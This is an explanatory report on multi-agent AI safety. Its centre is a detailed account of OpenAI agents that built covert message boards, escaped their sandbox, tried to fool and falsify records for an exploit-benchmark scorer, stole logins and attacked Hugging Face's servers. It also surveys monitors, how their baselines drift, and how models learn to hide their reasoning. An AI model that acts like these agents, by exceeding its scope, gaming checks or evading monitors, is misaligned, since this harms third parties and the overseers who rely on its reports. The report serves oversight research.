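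How an operator arranges a team affects how far a fault can spread. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six kinds of team and measured the loss in performance. Teams with a hierarchy lost 5.5%, teams of equals lost 10.5%, and teams that passed work down a line, with each agent building on whatever it received, lost 23.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to a senior agent that could compare several answers to the same question.

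The study also tested two forms of checking in the weaker structures. One told every agent that it could challenge the others' work, and the other added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In a three-agent programming team, a faulty coder reduced the score from 76 to 43, and the two measures together brought it back to 75. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models, and the faults were mistakes in the work rather than departures from the agents' scope. The general question is still more relevant than the specific scores. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, cites the study to support the view that network structure, routing and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads.

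Later work has complicated the case for hierarchies by showing that they protect well against a faulty worker but badly against a faulty central agent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false but plausible notice about a change of data source in six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams that had a reviewer. In teams coordinated by a central agent, an error in that agent reached the whole team, while an error in a worker spread to only 10–16% of it.

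Xie and colleagues also derive a threshold that depends on which agents read each other's output. A false claim tends to grow at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where β is the chance that an agent takes up the claim from one neighbour in a round, δ is the chance that it drops the claim again, and ρ measures how strongly the connections reinforce one another. If five agents all read each other's messages, ρ is 4. The values that best fitted the experiments with this kind of team were 0.37 for β and 0.025 for δ, so β × ρ is 1.48, far above δ. The fitted δ was close to zero in every structure, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim once they had accepted it. In a strictly one-way line of agents, ρ is zero and the claim cannot reinforce itself, but it can still travel from one end to the other.

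*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Relative to a single agent, teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold and teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4-fold. This gap is weaker evidence for central checking than it appears. Independent agents don't communicate, so their higher figure cannot come from errors spreading between them. It more likely reflects the lack of anyone to catch mistakes. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams. The coordinated teams used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

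Other results favour decentralised teams. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, describes a study in which teams with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised teams contained local errors. In another study it cites, structured review among agents reduced ethical violations by 89%. These studies used different tasks and faults, so they don't establish a single safest structure. An operator can learn more by finding out which agent's output all the others read and who checks that agent.

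Checking messages before they arrive seems to work better than relying on a reviewer role. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into claims, compares them with a record of confirmed facts and returns contradictions to the sender. Depending on its settings, it can also verify uncertain claims or mark them as unverified. The layer kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. In the epidemic model, this lowers q without reducing the number of handoffs, so the team can keep sharing work. A forbidden plan may be harder to catch this way than a false claim, because every fact in the plan can be true.

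Vaid's experiments show that cheating can spread even when a reviewer rejects nearly all of it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating rose to 30% when the honest agents said nothing, but to only 12% over the same period when they posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, one warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when they received the same warning and the cheat had no label.

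## The Hugging Face incident: what happened between the first deviation and the shutdown

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI began to deviate without anyone deliberately causing it, and by mid-July about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. In studies of how deviation spreads, researchers usually introduce the first deviation themselves. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation.

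OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, covers the months before the attack and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, concentrates on the week from 7 to 13 July and describes the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another in much more detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

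### Notes between agents in May and June

OpenAI ran these agents in isolated environments. The agents installed software from an internal package store, Artifactory, using a login that many of them shared. The store did not separate its users' activity, so an agent could leave a file there that other agents could find.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note in the store asking for an upload. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared login already let the agents write files, so a permission check would not have blocked the notes.

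By 26 May, agents had found a way through the store to the internet, partly by using the notes. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the private message board and noticed forbidden internet access around the same time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

In June, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task hides a piece of data called a flag, which the agent retrieves to prove its attack worked. The instructions allowed the agent to use only one specified flaw. On 26 June, ExploitGym agents took administrator control of the package store and kept it for more than a week.

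The alert came a day later, on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The responders had found the message board but apparently missed the administrator access, since OpenAI reports finding evidence of it only on 5 July. The company could therefore see a good deal on 27 June and could have stopped the run, but its staff did not judge the behaviour serious enough. Although stopping would have interrupted one test, letting it continue gave the agents another week inside the store, during which they shared logins and working commands on the board.

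### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store made it unavailable. Responders investigated on 5 July and found a user account and software changes that nobody had authorised. OpenAI made the repairs described earlier and, on 6 July, switched to a newly built store. It says the switch erased the old messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

The response was fairly quick but dealt with only part of the problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They had evidence of a break-in through a software flaw, and their repairs addressed that. If they had known what the team in May and the responders in June had seen, they would have had reason to ask whether agents that had learned to pass messages through one store would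 do the same in the next.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI restarted ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. By the afternoon of 8 July, some were already exchanging messages in the new store. That night another agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, concluded that the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same store, and it posted a request for ideas.

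Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reacted to the board with excitement, and that many immediately understood how to use it.

Within hours the agents had also worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so they could have submitted these and received full marks. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They spent most of the following days trying to get past that supposed check.

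Some agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these logins and several flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 production servers and copy private data and code. According to OpenAI, they took less than 13 hours to get from the first server to administrator-level access in several parts of the infrastructure.

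At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack were no longer running. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but they don't know which. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. One of these got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

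The sudden stop suggests that OpenAI could still have ended the attack at any time, but the company did not know it was happening. It had the evidence, since the messages were in its own package store and the agents' transcripts plainly described the hacking. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

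### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the source. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. By then, agents were attacking the company's research infrastructure. Some of them, running a different unreleased model, had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created another administrator account.

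Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had kept on an outside service, and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins during its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI by itself. OpenAI made the connection 69 days after the first note and a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI.

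### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 set up the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent then became the board's best-known organiser. It reasoned that it should find ways to delegate rather than do everything itself, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

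The organiser was influential but never controlled the whole board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it, often through other agents that had passed on part of their own assignments. When the attack on Hugging Face began, different agents took the lead. Removing the organiser would probably have slowed the group down without breaking it up.

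The agents pursued several projects at once. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions, and others tried to learn how the scorer worked. Still others developed ways for an agent to falsify the record of its own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of these methods, which the agents aimed at the automated scorer and hardly ever at people.

To avoid conflicts, agents named an owner for each piece of shared work and posted words such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped answering and the file disappeared. Another agent checked how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent that had restored it. A different agent followed the same custom less carefully, giving the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky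 step before going ahead.

Other customs spread by imitation. Two agents seem to have independently invented a personal mailbox after the main message list grew too long. The first mailbox received no messages, but other agents copied the second. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, but one agent followed a signed order without checking the signature.

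It is hard to say how much this organisation achieved. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group did things that no single agent of similar ability could have done, even in a long run. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They also wasted much effort, for example on confident theories about when their environments would restart. One agent predicted a wave of restarts and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the restarts did not come at the predicted time.

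### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the information the group wanted was available only to an agent that was about to finish, because the scorer ran after the agent had submitted its answer and could no longer act. An experiment on the scorer could therefore help the other agents but not the one that ran it, and might cause that agent to fail. Other experiments risked destroying an agent's test program or crashing its environment.

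Some agents volunteered anyway. The organiser often appointed a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to take part. One volunteer announced a test that might crash its environment and promised to report the result. It never posted again, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

Agents that had seen a flag obtained in the wrong way called themselves "poisoned", because they believed in the imaginary check and expected the scorer to disqualify them whatever they did next. A recruiter could therefore tell such an agent that it had nothing to lose. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours, and changed its mind again under pressure from a recruiter. In its reasoning, it mentioned fairness and the value of the result to many others. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the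 experiment.

OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and an agent that expects to fail its own task loses little by helping with someone else's. This could explain many of the cases without self-sacrifice, although some of the agents used words like "altruistic". Not every agent was willing to risk its own task. The one that first proposed experiments on the scorer prepared its own experiment, but estimated that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit and deleted it minutes before submitting.

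Failing agents that cheat on a test is an ordinary safeguard, but it gives them a reason to behave only while they still expect to pass. In these cases, the agents that believed they had already failed became the group's most useful volunteers.

### Why agents joined an attack they recognised as out of scope

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. This fits the experiments in which agents copied cheating much more readily after seeing it succeed.

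The 90% does not estimate the chance that any given agent would adopt such a plan, because the 533 agents were not a random sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the board, and the 533 had already spent hours among agents looking for ways to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label the reasons each of the 100 gave. An agent could have several reasons.

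| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| To see what they might find | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents or return a favour | 21 |

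The investigators did not check these labels in detail, so small differences mean little. But assignments were clearly not the main reason agents joined, which suggests that most did so on their own initiative. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions online more. An agent searching for records of earlier runs could have had either motive.

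Many agents knew they were leaving their authorised scope. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found many such statements and no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. At least some of the agents were therefore not acting on an honest misunderstanding, but the sample is too small to estimate how many.

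Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent recognised an upload as malicious and decided not to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen logins. A third, which had found access to an email account, asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. It obeyed when another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person. The group still went on breaking into the company's servers.

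No agent is known to have reported the behaviour to a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One noticed exposed logins and decided that reporting them was not its task. Others saw no way to report anything because no user was present in the test, but they did not look for a way. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, and so reported the behaviour to the agents responsible for it.

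### The causes OpenAI identified

OpenAI names three main causes, the first of which is impossible tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been possible, but ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of its targets could not be attacked in the intended way.

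Persistence made the difficulty worse. OpenAI had trained the unreleased research model behind most of the attack to keep working for a long time, and it rarely gave up. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Some of that increase may be because an agent that runs for days has more time to come across the messages.

The agents had also learned to collaborate. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channel even when the tool was switched off, and some earned rewards after doing so. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

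Training rewarded other shortcuts too. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Cheating increased over the training runs behind the incident. Training was therefore teaching the model that breaking restrictions could earn a reward, while also teaching it not to give up.

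These explanations are plausible, but OpenAI has not shown how much each contributed. To separate them, it would have to repeat the test with only solvable tasks, with a less persistent model or without the shared store. A second model, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, but that doesn't settle the question. It accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents, and the research model for nearly all the rest. Outsiders can't tell which model's agents were more likely to join because they don't know how many of each OpenAI launched.

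### What the outside investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. On the first two visits they had only about 285 selected transcripts, which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the agents' attack-related activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the final 1,300 or so transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main board. The figures for the board and its participants are therefore fairly reliable, although agents also used a few other channels.

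The interpretation of the agents' behaviour is less certain. Nobody could read that many long transcripts in six days, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the change had been approved on the message board. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

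Wijk and colleagues also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited direct quotation of the agents' private reasoning to 30 snippets. They say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

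The more serious limit was the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. The investigation stopped at 13 July, so it left out the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also left out the message boards of May, and it did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the warnings. Forlini notes the narrow period and adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI's own account is the only source outsiders have for the decisions of 27 June and 5–7 July.

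### Was the incident an outlier?

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents to deviate. It also stresses that the agents ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

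That is good evidence that a customer's agent is much less likely to start an incident like this, but weaker evidence about how bad one would be. One agent found the Hugging Face logins and a few worked out how to break in, while hundreds of others only had to join. If a hundredfold reduction still left one capable agent to make the first discovery, the others might follow it. But with so few agents willing to take part, the board might never have become active. To find out, OpenAI would have to test groups of agents as well as individual ones.

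The safeguards in OpenAI's products also did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI deliberately turns some of them off when it measures what a new model can do, so the most capable and least understood models will regularly run without them. Those tests need their own protection, and OpenAI agrees. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

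Its claim that the combination was rare is harder to accept, because the three events were connected. An impossible task gave a persistent agent a reason to keep searching, the search led it to the shared store, and there it found messages from agents in the same position. The impossible task was not a surprise either, since ExploitGym's creators had warned about unsolvable tasks. OpenAI itself says it cannot easily ensure that every training problem is solvable in the intended way.

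Staff had seen the message board in May and June, and the agents built another within about a day of the restart. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had shown a general tendency to improvise message boards since at least May.

Another board came to light in September 2026, this time on the public web. According to Fortune (2026), independent researchers known as the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board for roughly two months. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives the period as six weeks and counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents chose these names themselves, so there may have been more or fewer than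 3,700 agents. They shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions, and some posts suggested impersonating the wiki's moderators.

Accounts differ on what the agents were supposed to be doing. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI was probably testing their hacking skills, whereas Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) describes some kind of web research test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites that agents seemed to have used. Fortune (2026) adds that researchers believe the agents that used these sites were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face, and that they had permission to use the web.

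If that is right, agents improvised a shared channel even where they did not have to escape. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, suggests that agent escapes may be "the new normal" and, in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), expects more capable agents to find more ways of communicating and forming groups. The wiki supports his expectation about communication, because it brings the number of separate groups of agents that built unintended message boards to at least two. It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because swapping test answers on a neglected wiki is very different from breaking into a company's servers.

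## Detecting deviation from what agents do

OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their attack on Hugging Face, but every alert mentioned in OpenAI's report came from a side effect, such as network scanning, the package store failing or unusual account requests. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning, but mainly for the models its staff used for programming rather than for research runs.

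A detector compares an agent's behaviour with some standard, and the choice of standard largely determines which deviations it misses.

### What a detector compares behaviour with

The simplest standard is a written scope, which lists the tools and data an agent may use and the actions it may take. A program can check it quickly and give a clear reason for each alert. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, including the rules on whole traces that catch harm made up of permitted steps. AISI's testers had not thought to forbid social engineering, so a check against their written rules would not have flagged the messages to the maintainer. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *SentinelAgent* that their detector is only as good as the policies people write for it.

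A detector can flag deviations that nobody foresaw by comparing agents' behaviour with traces the operator has collected from ordinary sessions. But unusual behaviour is often harmless, such as the first invoice in a foreign currency. The traces can also contain deviations that nobody noticed. OpenAI's agents were using the package store as a message board from May, so a record of normal behaviour made in June would have included their notes.

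If the detector keeps updating the record, it can also come to treat slow change as normal. Suppose it compares the number of supplier files an agent opens each day with a running average, and raises an alarm when the number is 25% above it. Each evening, the new average is 70% of the old one plus 30% of that day's number. An agent that starts at 100 files and opens 5% more each day never gets more than about 17% above the average. After 30 days it is opening more than 430 files a day without triggering an alarm. A fixed average of 100 would have triggered an alarm on the fifth day, but it would also trigger one if the company took on more suppliers.

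The third option is to have a second AI model judge the behaviour. It can apply unwritten limits, for example that clearing a queue of invoices does not mean rejecting them all. But the second model can make the same mistakes as the agent, or adopt the agent's point of view, as happened in the investigation by Wijk et al. He et al. warn that a monitor built on a language model can also hallucinate, give inconsistent answers or be misled by text designed to deceive it.

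### Following messages and tool calls

He and colleagues combine all three standards in a monitor that uses the system's configuration and its execution traces, which record messages and tool calls. The monitor doesn't need access to the model's internals, so an operator can use it with models rented from another company.

The monitor represents the system as a graph in which each agent or tool is a node and each message or tool call is an edge. Before the system runs, the monitor draws the connections that the configuration allows. During a run, it adds the ones that the agents use. It then checks each node (whether the agent kept to its role), each edge (whether the message contains a planted instruction) and each path through several nodes.

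He and colleagues use a language model to propose suspicious paths, which security experts review and extend. The researchers also considered treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as an attack, but this would have produced too many false alarms. When a run matches a suspicious path, the monitor repeats its checks on the nodes and edges at a more sensitive setting. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person.

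They tried the monitor on two systems, using attacks they had staged. The first was an email assistant with agents that classify, summarise and answer messages. In one attack, an email asked the assistant to forward a link to a malicious website, and it did. In another, a stranger asked what the user was doing, and the assistant checked the calendar and replied that he was busy with his wife's dinner. The assistant also checks the calendar when it answers legitimate emails, so the monitor could not detect the attack from the path alone and also had to examine the content of the messages.

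The second system was Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. A text file contained the claim that it could only be read by running it as a program. The agent that runs code warned that this might be unsafe and asked for confirmation. The user in the test approved, and the program uploaded a private file to an outside server.

He and colleagues report that the monitor detected these attacks, but give no rates for missed attacks or false alarms. The case studies therefore show that a graph can help explain an attack that passes through several agents, but not how well the monitor would find deviations nobody had planned. He and colleagues also assume that the monitor itself stays intact. An operator can't take that for granted, because an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring in October.

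### Signals inside the model

A language model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, use these numbers to look for attacks that leave an agent's messages looking normal. Their system, AcMAS, records the activations in the model's final layer at the last token of each response. It averages these over ordinary runs to get a reference point, μ. For a new response with activations h, it calculates

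δ = 1 − ⟨h/‖h‖, μ⟩

The second term measures how closely the new activations match the reference in direction, so δ grows as they diverge. AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS by planting misleading text that imitated ordinary requests, altering the results that tools returned, and putting false information in agents' memories. They compromised up to 40% of the agents. AcMAS found 92–95% of the compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4–7% of the others. An older method based on interaction graphs did much worse, especially when agents worked at irregular intervals rather than in fixed rounds. Checking the activations took about 0.2% of the time the model needed to write its response.

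These are strong results, but they depend on access to activations. Developers have it, and so do operators who run open-weight models on their own machines, but customers who rent a model usually don't. Every compromised agent in the tests had also received false or hostile material, so AcMAS may be partly detecting that material rather than the deviation itself. Xu and colleagues did not test agents that deviate without reading such material, such as one that decides by itself to use a password it found.

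AcMAS can update its reference point with the same 70/30 weighting as the supplier files example. In one test, removing the updates lowered its F1 score from 0.95 to 0.87. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are real. Xu and colleagues recognise that an attacker could shift the reference gradually, and suggest updating it only with behaviour classified as normal. This would not have helped with the supplier files, because the detector classified every day as normal. A fixed reference may be better. AcMAS used one for agents working at irregular intervals and still scored 0.92–0.94. However, a fixed reference has to be recalculated when the agents take on a different kind of work.

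In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) use a simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about its next step. They call an agent rogue if its confusion is likely to make the whole team fail, which is a much broader definition than continued action outside its scope. The failures they studied arose naturally while agents played co-operative games.

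In one version of the main game, one agent knows what a culprit looks like and the other has descriptions of the suspects. The monitor records the probabilities the model assigns when it names a suspect, and calculates their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If the model gives four suspects a 25% chance each, the entropy H is 2 bits. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, H is about 0.24 bits. The monitor estimates the team's chance of success from the entropy, two related statistics and the number of turns taken. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the software restarts the conversation so the team can try again.

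With up to two restarts for each agent, Qwen-2.5-72B won 72% of games, up from 60%. When Barbi and colleagues used their worst monitor to trigger the restarts, the model won only 62%, so restarting helped little without a good signal for when to do it. Restarts also made games 1.9 times as long on average across the models. In a separate fishing game, an older Qwen model kept the fish stock alive in 55% of runs instead of 35%, but with only 20 runs in each condition, the difference could easily be chance.

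Barbi and colleagues also examined 50 interventions by the monitor. They found a real problem in 38, most often a false statement by one of the agents. The other 12 may have been false alarms.

This method needs the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services provide for the most likely tokens. It also needs past tasks with known outcomes, so that the monitor can learn what failure looks like. It is better suited to detecting confusion than deliberate deviation, because an agent that has found a working password and decided to use it may be certain about its next step.

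### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an operator runs a million sessions, of which 100 are rogue. A detector flags 95% of the rogue sessions and 1% of the ordinary ones. It produces 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of the alerts are real. In general, if r is the share of sessions that are rogue, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

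At ten minutes each, reviewing the 10,094 alerts would take one person nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year of work. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred alerts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table assumes that each check has the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate.

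| When the operator gets an alert | Rogue sessions flagged | Ordinary sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the session | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| At least one of two independent checks flags it | about 100 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Two independent checks both flag it | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

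Requiring two independent checks to agree cuts the review time to about 32 hours but misses ten rogue sessions instead of five. Most of this benefit disappears if the checks make the same mistakes, so running the same model twice is a poor second check. He and colleagues reuse their detection models at a more sensitive setting, which can find more attacks but won't reliably filter out false alarms. A better pair might be a model that reads the agent's reasoning and a program that checks which accounts the agent used.

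Experiments can make a detector look much more precise than it would be in ordinary use, because they contain so many deviations. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, 96% of alerts were real and the false-alarm rate was 4%. If AcMAS kept its detection and false-alarm rates on the million sessions, it would produce about 40,000 false alerts, and only 0.24% of all alerts would be real. Of Barbi and colleagues' 50 interventions, 38 responded to real problems, but failure was also common in the games they used.

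False alarms are more likely in long sessions if the detector checks every step. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per step and errors are independent, 63% of 100-step sessions will have at least one false alarm.

An operator may not need to catch most rogue sessions if they belong to one outbreak. Suppose a strict detector flags 10% of rogue sessions and one in 100,000 ordinary ones. Among a million sessions, 100 of them rogue, it would produce about ten real alerts and ten false ones. If the 100 rogue sessions are working together and the detector's misses are independent, the chance of missing all of them is less than 1 in 30,000. Agents that share a model and a plan may escape detection in the same way, which would make the real chance higher. The strict detector would be a poor choice for 100 unrelated deviations, because about 90 of them would go unnoticed.

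OpenAI is adding a strict kind of detector that it calls "deception-based tripwires". For example, an operator could leave a fake password in a shared folder. No legitimate task requires it, so an attempt to use it is rarely innocent. This tripwire might have caught the payment agent that searched for a password to correct the supplier register. It would miss an agent that never finds the fake password or that recognises it as fake.

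### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it can make a deviation much easier to judge. If a payment agent opens a shared folder, the action looks the same whether the agent is searching for a delivery note or a password, but its reasoning may show which.

OpenAI's older paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that reading an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In programming tasks, the weaker model GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking, so operators may not need a monitor as capable as the agent. They do need access to the agent's reasoning, which customers get only if the developer provides it.

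After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to training and testing. The monitors check reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs of cheating, deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. They notify staff of concerning activity and page them at any hour about the most serious cases. OpenAI says its current system would have detected the early activity in July and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

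The claim is plausible. Agents reached the public internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers, so a monitor would have had plenty to find before then. According to OpenAI, the agents also reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the scorer. They tried to falsify the records of their actions, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors use.

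But this tested the monitor on a known case. With hindsight, OpenAI improved its reviews of past runs to better detect the kinds of behaviour involved in the attack. If the present monitor benefited from the same work, catching the attack is weak evidence that it would catch the next deviation, which may look different. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged the security team about one in ten ordinary sessions could have caught the attack too, but it would be unusable. A convincing test would run the monitor on many ordinary sessions and on deviations its developers had never examined, and report how many of each it flagged.

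The same caution applies to OpenAI's auto-review, in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Missing a few might not have mattered because the agents took dangerous actions repeatedly, but auto-review would have only one chance to catch a single irreversible action.

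An earlier alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, and OpenAI's staff did not stop it after the alert of 27 June.

### When training hides the evidence

Penalising a model during training when its reasoning reveals a shortcut may teach it to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning and still take it. *CoT Monitoring* found that including the monitor in the training reward could produce better-behaved agents if the training pressure was low. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the paper's other result, that models learned to hide their intent under enough pressure. He argues that developers should never train against the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

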